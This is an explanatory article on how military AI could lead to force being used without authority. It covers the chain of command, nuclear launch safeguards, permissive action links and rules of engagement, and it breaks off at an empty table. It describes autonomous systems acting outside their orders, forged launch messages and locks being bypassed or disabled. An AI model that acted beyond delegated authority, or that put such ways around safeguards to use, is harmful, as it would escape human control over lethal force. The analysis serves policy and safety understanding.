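# Military AI and the chain of command: how force could be used without authority, and how that is prevented

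## What a chain of command is, and what it means to bypass one

A chain of command is the line of people through which orders pass in an armed force, from the political leader who decides to use force down to the soldier, sailor or pilot who uses it. It exists so that the people holding the weapons use them when, and only when, someone entitled to give the order has given it. Military AI is software, much of it built with machine learning, that armed forces use to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and guide or fire weapons. As it takes over work that officers and crews used to do, it raises the question of whether an armed force could kill people or destroy things without a decision from anyone entitled to make it.

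People who worry about the unauthorized use of force often speak of AI "bypassing" the chain of command. They use the word for several different events, some of which break no rule. Telling these events apart requires the older ideas of authority, control and delegation, and a dilemma that scholars first described for nuclear weapons.

### One strike order, from leader to weapon

Suppose a president decides to destroy an ammunition depot across the border. She tells her defence minister, who passes the order to the general in charge of the region. The general hands the task to an air commander, whose staff choose an aircraft, a missile and a time. The pilot gets the coordinates and some limits, for instance that he must not fire if civilian vehicles are inside the fence. He flies out, checks that he has the right building and releases the missile.

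Authority is the right to order or carry out an act, and everyone in this story has some of it. The air commander, for example, may choose which aircraft to send but not which country to attack. Authority differs from ability. Once in the air, the pilot can hit anything within range but is entitled to hit only one building. The missile has no authority, however capable it is. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment", so it comes with the post, and nobody acquires it by getting hold of a weapon. In the same dictionary, to "commit" an aircraft or a missile unit is to have it prepare for an attack that nobody has yet authorised, so an order to prepare does not include permission to attack.

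Control is a commander's ability to see how an order is turning out and change it. If the pilot reports buses beside the depot, the air commander can call off the strike. Once the pilot has fired the missile, the commander may have no way to stop it, in which case he has lost control of the strike even though he still has authority over it.

Delegation means giving a subordinate permission in advance to act within stated limits. The president could have told the general that he may destroy any ammunition depot in the border district over the next ten days. He would then choose the depots, and she might hear of each strike only afterwards. Both would still regard every strike as lawful, because she gave the permission and set its limits. Armies could not function without delegation. American commanders issue a statement of "commander's intent" so that subordinates can pursue the aim "without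 further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned", as the Department of Defense puts it. But the dictionary describes the command authority of a US combatant commander (the officer who heads all forces in a region or for a given function) as something he cannot delegate.

Force is unauthorised when nobody with the authority to order or permit it has done so, so a strike that no leader ordered individually can still be fully authorised. In the strict sense, a bypass happens when someone or something uses force, or in practice decides to use it, without the person whose decision the rules require. In ordinary debate, people use the word much more broadly.

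### The American definitions of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders US security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

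The most important word in the definition is "individuals". The older Pentagon dictionary defines the chain as a succession of commanding officers. The newer wording can also include the civilians at the top. That fits the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which traces the chain from the American people through the President to the warfighter. In both definitions, the chain consists of people. Software can transmit an order, as a radio does, but under this wording it cannot be a link that holds authority. The memorandum does not state this, but it is hard to read the definition any other way.

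Controllability and steerability, by contrast, are properties of a machine, and neither definition specifies who controls or steers it. A fleet of drones that follows a mutinous colonel's instructions exactly is steerable, and if he can also watch it and call it back, it is controllable. The memorandum requires both properties of all AI the agencies adopt, and it orders an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so that the systems "respect the chain of command". Its public text does not set out how a system would check that the person instructing it belongs to that chain, though a classified annex was to follow within 90 days. This gap matters because the memorandum places accountability for AI use inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo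 Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the classic account of why leaders struggle to keep force under authority. In his account, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Specialists call the "always" requirement positive control and the "never" requirement negative control. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, leaders want to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches, but they also want an enemy to believe that retaliation is certain even after a surprise attack.

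Preventing unauthorised launches conflicts with making sure genuine orders get through, because every lock, second key or extra approval is one more thing that can fail or that an enemy can destroy.

Feaver sorted the possible answers by who holds the means to use the weapons. Under assertive control, leaders keep them. A missile crew can't fire until its superiors send something it needs, such as the code for a permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon. If the capital is destroyed first, the crew may be unable to fire at all. Under delegative control, commanders in the field hold everything they need, so they can still fire if the capital is destroyed. The "never" half of the problem then depends on their discipline, because they are able to fire even under strict orders not to.

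Governments can revisit this choice. Narang (2020) pointed out that some nuclear states cannot risk having a force that fails when they most need it, and that they may loosen control as a crisis unfolds, which changes the risk of deliberate, accidental and unauthorised use. Arceneaux has argued that states endanger stability between the two sides if, early in a crisis, they give lower commanders the ability to fire. The theory on this subject is old and rather limited. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) still considered the frameworks that Feaver and Scott Sagan developed just after the Cold War the most direct ones available.

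Feaver's question about the means of use also applies to ordinary weapons. If a drone needs a radio signal from its operator before it can fire, the operator controls the means of use, but an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming the signal. A drone that needs no signal keeps working despite jamming, but it also keeps working when the operator wants it to stop.

### In the loop, on the loop

A system with a "human in the loop" needs a person's approval before each action. If there is instead a "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it, so supervision is limited by the time and information that person has to intervene.

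The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Engaging a target means attacking it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress.

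A change in settings and procedure could move the same weapon from one category to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on whether to attack, which puts a human in the loop.

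A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. Because it doesn't fire anything itself, it was long left out of arguments about autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile carries out the attack. The proposal has some merit, since choosing the target is the larger part of the decision. But it risks blurring a distinction that commanders need, between software that can set off an attack and software that can only suggest one.

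American doctrine is changing on the same point. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (Bloomberg News, June 2026) reported on targeting guidance that the Pentagon had revised two months earlier without announcing it. The guidance describes present practice as human in the loop, meaning that "a human initiates actions", and describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was speaking of the present, so this can be true even if the guidance is right about future systems.

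### Four things people call a bypass

People sometimes say a machine bypassed the chain of command when it acted under a permission that was too broad. Suppose a commander permits drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley until nightfall, and one of them destroys a vehicle he would have spared if asked. No human chose that vehicle, but the drone stayed within its permission, so ordinarily nobody has broken a rule unless the commander had no right to give so broad a permission or gave it carelessly. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that US policy requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, which state when and against whom a force may use its weapons.

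It is sometimes hard to tell whether an attack falls within the permission a commander gave. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If it does and attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

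The usual complaint about decision-support software is that a human approves what the machine has in effect decided. For example, an officer might receive sixty proposed targets in an hour, know only what the software shows her about them, and approve fifty-nine. The chain of command is formally intact because the right person gave the approval. She has complied with the rule if it requires only her approval, but if it requires her judgement, she may well have broken it, and that would be very hard to establish. The US standard for weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

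A system that acts outside its orders is a much clearer case. A missile meant for a depot might hit a bus station, or software permitted only to recommend targets might send a target straight to a gun battery. A forged order has the same result, because the machine carries out an instruction from someone with no right to give it. Nobody with authority ordered or permitted the attack, so it is unauthorised force in the full sense and breaks the most basic rule of the chain. No person is necessarily to blame, because everyone may have followed procedure and the cause may have been a fault or a clever enemy. The 2012 version of the US directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists include jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the possible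 causes. The term is wider than disobedience because it also covers excessive collateral damage. Whether a strike on a truck was authorised may depend entirely on how the commander worded the permission.

In the remaining case the machine may work perfectly. A person uses it to avoid needing other people's consent. The president who wanted the depot destroyed needed a minister, a general, an air commander with a staff, a pilot and a ground crew, and any of them could have objected, stalled or refused. With drones that take instructions directly from her office she needs hardly any of them. (The company that supplies the software might object, though NSPM-11 has a clause meant to stop vendors from disabling systems that the forces depend on.)

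Whether a leader breaks a rule by bypassing others depends on whose agreement the law requires. If the constitution requires a vote of the legislature, or a standing order requires two people to act together, she breaks the rule by acting without that agreement. A colonel who turns drones on his own government also breaks a rule, because he has no authority to use them that way. But most people in a chain of command have no legal veto, only the practical power to refuse work that can't go ahead without them. A leader who is entitled to order a strike and replaces reluctant pilots with machines may therefore follow every rule while removing a check that others had counted on. If the order itself is unlawful, she breaks the law by giving it, and there is no longer a pilot who might refuse to carry it out.

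## How nuclear forces prevent an unauthorised launch

In the United States, only the president may order a nuclear strike, but carrying out the order takes many people. The president has no launch key. The officers who have the keys lack the codes they need until an order reaches them, and the weapon stays inert until it receives the right signals. An unauthorised launch would require several people or devices to fail at the same time, and the system depends on that being very unlikely.

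### From the president to the launch crews

Feaver has pointed out that a launch order can begin with the military waking the president or with the president waking the military. Cold War planners designed most of the procedure for the first case. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground radars can confirm its path about ten minutes after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications, the warning system compares two independent sources that rely on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in a heat sensor will probably not cause one in a radar. Senior officers then bring the president into an emergency conference. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, cites expert estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to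 respond was at risk.

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the football. It holds a short menu of prepared strikes, which lawyers have already reviewed, and equipment for talking to the command centre. The president can choose from the menu or do nothing. He can also ask Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces, for a new strike. Its planners can prepare a small one fairly quickly, but a new plan involving hundreds of weapons would take too long in a crisis.

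Before anyone acts on the president's order, he has to prove his identity. This is part of authentication, which means checking that an order comes from the person entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it on the way. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how the duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card, the "biscuit". The card does not unlock any weapon, so a thief could at most use it to try to impersonate the president. The greater danger of losing it is that the president would have trouble authenticating a genuine order. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his codes for months, and after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981 the FBI recovered Reagan's codes from a hospital bin.

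The command centre then turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a coded text of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the time of launch, codes that show the message is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Staff could send it about a minute after the president gives his order. If an attack has destroyed the Pentagon's centre, a crew aboard a specially equipped aircraft can send it instead. Each launch crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares the codes on it with those in the message.

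The crew's check is separate from the president's. It shows that the message came from the command centre, or at least from somebody with the command centre's codes. The crew cannot check the biscuit and has to trust that the duty officer did.

The launch procedure depends on the weapon. The American land-based missile, the Minuteman, stands in silos in squadrons of fifty, and five underground launch centres control each squadron. Two officers staff each centre. They enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles with the codes they have received and turn their keys together at the set time. Each centre's key turn counts as one vote, and the missiles launch after two votes. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take the firing key from a safe, and a launch reportedly requires four people. Land-based missiles can launch within a few minutes of the order and submarine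 missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

Missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside the crew to use their nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. Feaver calls this kind of control assertive. The ten officers of a Minuteman squadron hold the launch keys, but even if they all agreed to launch without orders, they would still need the code.

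### The second person

The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon, not only during a launch. At least two people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), an American research institute, describes the rule as a way to divide the ability to act among several people, which makes it more likely that the weapons are used only with the right authority. Engineers have sometimes enforced the rule through the layout of the equipment. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II, an older missile whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to work both.

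A second person can't prevent an unauthorised launch if both people want one. The Pentagon therefore screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Officials check each candidate's background, health, personnel file and qualifications, and conduct an interview. They keep evaluating those they accept, and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

Screening makes it less likely that any one officer will wrongly turn a launch key, and requiring a second officer makes it less likely that one officer's lapse will cause a launch. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly turn a key once in thirty opportunities. If their lapses were independent, both would do so together about once in nine hundred. But neither measure helps if someone deceives both officers with the same convincing message. Good training may even make a launch more likely in that case, since well-trained officers carry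 out a message more reliably.

### Two votes out of five

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five centres has a probability of 0.001 of voting for a launch that nobody ordered, and that the centres go wrong independently. If one vote were enough, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about 1 in 200. But a launch takes two votes, and the chance that any particular pair of centres both go wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Five centres make ten possible pairs, so the chance of a wrongful launch is about 1 in 100,000.

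The same rule must also let a valid order through. Suppose that each of the five centres is working with probability 0.9, again independently, and that every working centre obeys. A valid order then fails only if fewer than two centres are working. The probability that none is working is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the probability that exactly one is working is 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00045. The total probability of failure is therefore 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,200.

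The same arithmetic for other voting rules gives the following:

| Votes required out of five | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | 2 in 5 |

With these numbers, a second vote is worth requiring because it makes a wrongful launch 500 times less likely and still lets nearly every valid order through. A third vote would further reduce a risk that is already small, but one valid order in 120 would fail, which a government that relies on certain retaliation would probably not accept. The figures for valid orders are also optimistic because they assume no attack. If an attack left each centre with only an even chance of working, the two-vote rule would block almost one valid order in five.

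Designers can further reduce the risk of a wrongful launch by letting the other centres cancel a vote they did not expect. Two crews who voted wrongly could then launch only if none of the other three crews cancelled the vote. But a crew that can cancel a false launch can also delay a real one, by mistake or on purpose, which brings back some of the risk that requiring only two votes was meant to avoid.

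The two-vote rule also limits what conscientious officers can do by refusing. Knight-Boyle notes that a launch could still go ahead even if six of a squadron's ten officers refused. Four could stop it, but only if they sat in four different centres, because each refusal blocks only the vote of that officer's centre.

### One message to all five

The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the five centres fail independently. That is reasonable if the danger is a disturbed officer or a faulty switch, since a breakdown in one centre does not cause a breakdown in the next. But all five centres receive the same message. If someone forges an order with the right codes, every crew, following procedure correctly, will compare it with the card in the safe, find that it matches and vote to launch.

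If the chance that such a forgery reaches the squadron is 1 in 10,000 and the centres are working, the total risk of a wrongful launch is about 1 in 9,000, and nearly all of it comes from the forgery. Even requiring all five centres to agree would only lower the risk to about 1 in 10,000, whereas the table puts it near zero. Protection against forgery comes from the secrecy of the codes and the honesty and competence of whoever sends them.

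Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an American unit guarding a bomb in Europe for an allied air force hands it over only after valid orders have arrived through both the NATO and American chains of command. This makes the two checks partly independent, because a forger would have to break into two systems run by different people. However, a failure in either chain would delay a genuine order.

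Genuine messages can also weaken the safeguards at every launch centre at once. Blair and his co-authors traced what happens after a president orders a limited strike. Normally the crews get a selective code that unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. But a president who is about to board a helicopter, and is unsure whether he will be able to communicate later, has reasons to release more. He might send codes for follow-up strikes, or even the universal unlock code, which goes to all crews and command posts at once and frees all the weapons. The crews would then have everything they need to launch. Two votes would be enough to launch missiles that the president had not meant to launch, and a submarine cut off from its superiors could fire on its own.

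Locking the weapons again is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new codes and someone has to carry them to each base. Blair and colleagues estimate that this often takes a full day for the land-based missiles, while some submarines may need days or weeks just to return to port. They conclude that no system can both give commanders flexibility in a nuclear war and rule out unauthorised launches, and they want the United States to rely less on limited strikes. Nobody has fought such a war, so they argue from how the system works and what a president would probably want. Their argument is still persuasive because the president in their scenario has good reasons for each decision.

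Computers could also cause several safeguards to fail at once. The older communications network was hard to hack mainly because it was not connected to the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects it to become more exposed as the Pentagon modernises it. The system has some 250 parts by one estimate, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered an independent review of the risk that a cyberattack could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

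### Locks and switches inside the weapon

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon, is meant to prevent a launch or detonation if somebody steals the weapon or a host country's soldiers seize it, when there is no launch crew to stop them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists early types with four-digit codes and later ones with six or twelve digits, which lock up after a limited number of wrong tries. Without such a limit, a thief who needed ten seconds per try could work through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. With six digits and a limit of, say, ten tries, he would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, however much time he had.

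Someone without the code for a nuclear weapon's permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use, might try to bypass it by rewiring the weapon. The first PALs were fairly easy to bypass this way, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. Some weapons also have an active protection system, which detects tampering and automatically damages or destroys critical parts. A command disablement system makes the weapon useless when a person triggers it, as guards might do if they were about to lose control of the weapon. Not every weapon has all of these devices, partly because designers trade safety features against performance.

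Other sensors prevent the weapon from arming until they detect the flight conditions its designers expected, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) points out that a thief would therefore have to launch the weapon properly as well as open its locks.

Strong links and weak links are meant mainly to prevent accidents. Engineers enclose the parts that set off the explosion in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, such as lightning. Energy can pass through the barrier only at the strong links, which are mechanical switches that respond to one particular pattern of pulses, usually 24 steps long. A wrong pattern jams the switch. Modern weapons have two of these switches. The pattern for the first signifies that a person intends to use the weapon, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The pattern for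 the second comes from the flight sensors.

A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, and engineers design it to fail early, for instance by melting at a fairly low temperature. A fire should therefore ruin the weak link, and leave the weapon unable to detonate, before it can destroy the barrier or a strong link.

The Pentagon requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident. If all of the nearly 4,000 American weapons just met the first requirement, the chance that any of them would detonate prematurely under normal conditions would be about 1 in 250,000. These are design standards, and the probabilities are too small to confirm by observing weapons. The record is at least encouraging, since Elliott counts dozens of accidents with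 American weapons and none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. At Palomares in Spain in 1966, however, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off and scattered plutonium over a farming village.

Designers gave the two strong-link switches in a weapon different patterns, and generally different construction, so that a flaw in one should not turn up in the other. Launch crews cannot differ in this way, because they all have to follow the same procedure and act on the same message.

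### How the locks came about, and who went without them

The United States originally adopted permissive action links (PALs) because it distrusted its allies. Around 1960, American inspectors visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs. On one German runway, a German pilot sat in the cockpit of an armed aircraft, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

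The weapons laboratories proposed a coded lock deep inside the bomb, called a permissive action link (PAL), and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in NATO with National Security Action Memorandum 160. The armed forces long resisted PALs but eventually accepted them, partly because locked bombs could be scattered in a crisis to protect them from attack without losing control of them. Adoption was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no PAL. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

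Decades later, the locks in the stockpile still reflected the distrust of allies. In Elliott's list for 2005, bombs meant for fighter aircraft, which allies could carry, had twelve-digit locks, while bombs for American B-2 bombers had six-digit locks. He marked the locks on the warheads of land-based and submarine missiles as unknown.

The US Navy went without PALs at sea for longest. It argued that submarines were unlikely to be captured, that no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and that radio contact was so unreliable that a crew might never receive a code from Washington. The navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews retained some technical ability to launch without contact with higher authority until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device to the Trident missile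 system. For decades, some of the most destructive American weapons were therefore under what Feaver calls delegative control.

Elliott writes that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, set all the codes for the Minuteman locks to 00000000 so that the locks would not slow down a launch. By Elliott's account, the locks went into real use only in 1977.

The story is disputed, and Elliott's own paper gives reasons for caution. He puts the installation nearly twenty years earlier, but Robert McNamara, who ordered it, did not become defence secretary until 1961. Elliott also notes that an eight-digit code fits none of the usual PAL types and that it is unclear what kind of lock the silo missiles had. The motive is still believable, because commanders who worried about being too slow had reason to dislike the locks. If the story is true, a political leader ordered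 a safeguard and the people it was meant to restrain disabled it. A launch would still have required the second officer and the second vote, but the crews would already have known the code.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

For part of the Cold War, US presidents deliberately delegated some of their control over nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send an order to its forces. President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had. In April 1956 he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

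The weakness of this delegation was that the commander himself judged whether the attack was major and whether there was time to call the president. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war "on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place.

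Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, covered what to do if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. (The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter to guard against a similar danger.) Until 1968 the orders included an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, apparently no matter which of them had attacked. At a meeting that October, every adviser present told President Johnson to revise them. Among other changes, he ordered commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

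Later presidents withdrew more of these permissions. The last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, though the date is uncertain because much of the record remains secret. That permission had allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield nuclear weapons under severe restrictions, and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that leaders gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. The choice also became easier once satellites could give warning and orders could reach the crews in seconds, because a president then gave up less by keeping the decision to himself.

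### A genuine order that nobody should obey

All these checks establish who gave an order, but not whether it is lawful or wise. A technician may not work on a warhead without a second qualified person watching, but the president may order its use without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on command and control, he does not need the consent of his military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must pass on and carry out his order. In that sense, a president cannot bypass the chain of command in a nuclear launch, because the rules require nobody else's decision.

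The American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote that nobody was to release another bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Three years later President Truman said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The locks, votes and keys that came later also guard against an overeager officer. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, observes that today's reformers worry more about a president ordering an unwise first strike. American policy also rules out leaving the launch decision to AI, but this keeps the decision with the president and so does not address the reformers' worry.

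Officers have a duty to disobey an unlawful order, and the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons, but few officers are in a position to judge whether a launch order is lawful. A launch crew underground sees a short coded message and does not know why the president sent it, and officers may presume that an order from their superiors is legal. In practice, this safeguard depends on the staff of the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. Kehler said that if a president had called him unexpectedly, he would have asked what was happening and whether the country's vital interests were at stake. He found it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but admitted that it was possible. This is one retired general's view of how he and his colleagues would behave, and it is hard to know how reliable it is.

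Questions like Kehler's also take time, which the military would have if the president ordered a strike on a quiet day but would hardly have if missiles were on their way. War creates a different difficulty, because it makes more orders lawful. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but that there was little protection against one who was erratic in a war. His example was a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans, which could count as proportionate if planners showed that it would have that effect.

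A lawful launch order may still be a terrible idea, but an officer has no legal ground to refuse it. Officials who feared such an order, including James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Trump's first term, could do little more than ask subordinates to check with them before acting on it.

An honest, sane president could also order a launch because of a false alarm. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile, and a text message correcting it did not go out for 38 minutes. The military had seen no missile and did not react. If a false alarm reached the president and he believed it and ordered a launch, he would identify himself correctly, the codes would match and the crews would turn their keys. Comparing satellite and radar data makes this less likely,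 but a president who decides quickly may give the order before the radar data arrives.

Other countries have been less willing to leave the launch decision to one person, at least on paper. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) found that nearly every nuclear state concentrates the authority in a single leader, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees larger differences between countries. In Britain the prime minister gives the order, but defence officials who think it wrongful can lawfully appeal to the monarch, who is formally the commander-in-chief. Parliament could also remove the prime minister with a vote of no confidence. Neither check seems likely to work in the few minutes after a missile warning, though they might matter if a prime minister spent days preparing a first strike.

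Pakistan, like India, has a council to authorise nuclear use. An article in War on the Rocks connects such arrangements with parliamentary government, in which people expect leaders to decide together even if the law lets the prime minister decide alone. This expectation may provide some restraint, but it is weaker than a veto.

A council also controls only the order to launch. Whether a unit in the field could fire without that order depends on who holds the codes and whether the weapon has a lock. Pakistan's Daily Times reported that the country's nuclear establishment claims to have developed its own locks. That claim is weak evidence on its own, because a government would have good reason to make it even if the locks were poor. The council's consent gives much less protection if the codes travel with the weapons or commanders receive them early in a crisis.

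In the United States, several members of Congress and outside experts want to add a second decision-maker for a first strike. One bill would require Congress to approve the strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the enemy is already attacking. Knight-Boyle doubts that such schemes would work. She argues that officials would disagree over whether the exception applied, that delay could weaken deterrence, and that an unelected official would in effect gain a veto over the elected commander-in-chief. She adds that if the rule covered every launch, the death of the second official could leave the country unable to respond. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist.

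Her objections about delay are strong against any rule that covers retaliation, but much weaker against Betts and Waxman's rule, which leaves the president free to answer an attack. If nobody is attacking, an hour spent finding the attorney general would do little harm compared with a mistaken nuclear strike. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, and so is the question of whom to choose. The president appoints both the defence secretary and the attorney general, and could dismiss either one for refusing to sign, then ask the replacement.

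## How conventional forces control who may fire

Conventional forces have too many weapons to keep them all locked until a code arrives from the capital. If a general spent one minute approving each of the 5,000 shells an army fired in a day, he would need more than 83 hours. There is often too little time as well. A warship may not see a missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second until it is 27 kilometres away, which leaves the crew 90 seconds to respond. Radio contact also fails, and an enemy will try to jam it just when a unit most needs to shoot.

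Commanders of conventional forces give most permissions to fire in advance and rely on their subordinates to stay within them. Feaver calls this delegative control. Governments can accept it because a single mistake, such as a shell that hits the wrong house and kills a family, does less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch, which could destroy a city and start a war.

### The chain in American law

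Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2011), the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command. Congress wrote this rule in 1986, after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and the invasion of Grenada had raised doubts about who commanded whom. The army, navy and other services organise, train and equip forces, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and the combatant commands conduct operations. The army's chief of staff therefore has no authority to order an air strike. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes on the secretary's orders but commands no forces in the field.

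The law fixes only these top links. Under *10 USC 164*, the combatant commander prescribes the chain of command below him, so the air commander and the pilot are in it because he or his subordinates put them there. The part of section 162 that sets out the chain also begins with the words "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president could apparently direct, lawfully, that the secretary or the general be left out.

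### Permission to fire

Political leaders and senior commanders, advised by lawyers, approve rules of engagement for each operation. These rules set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, and which weapons it may use. A lower commander can usually make the rules stricter but needs permission to loosen them. The rules are often stricter than the law of war, because leaders may have political reasons to forbid a lawful attack, such as one close to a neutral country's border.

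If the leaders have declared an enemy army hostile, a soldier may attack its members on sight. He may attack other people only for what they do, which in American rules means a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Soldiers keep the right to defend themselves under almost any rules, and this is the widest delegation of authority to use force. A nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide, without consulting a superior, whether the driver of an approaching car intends to attack or has bad brakes.

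Allies in the same operation can have different rules. An article for The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner country's software. He asks his legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. An Australian commander answers to Australian law, so he may have no authority to order a strike that the partner's rules allow.

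Air defence units also get a weapons control order, which commanders can change from hour to hour and from one area to the next. "Weapons free" means that a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order from a superior.

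Suppose, as an invented example, that fifteen enemy aircraft and five friendly ones approach a battery. The crew correctly identifies eight as hostile and three as friendly. It cannot identify the other nine, of which seven are hostile and two are friendly aircraft with broken transponders. If no enemy attacks the battery itself and no superior steps in, the orders have these results:

| Order | Enemy aircraft the crew may attack | Friendly aircraft the crew may attack | Enemy aircraft that get through |
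|---|---|---|---|
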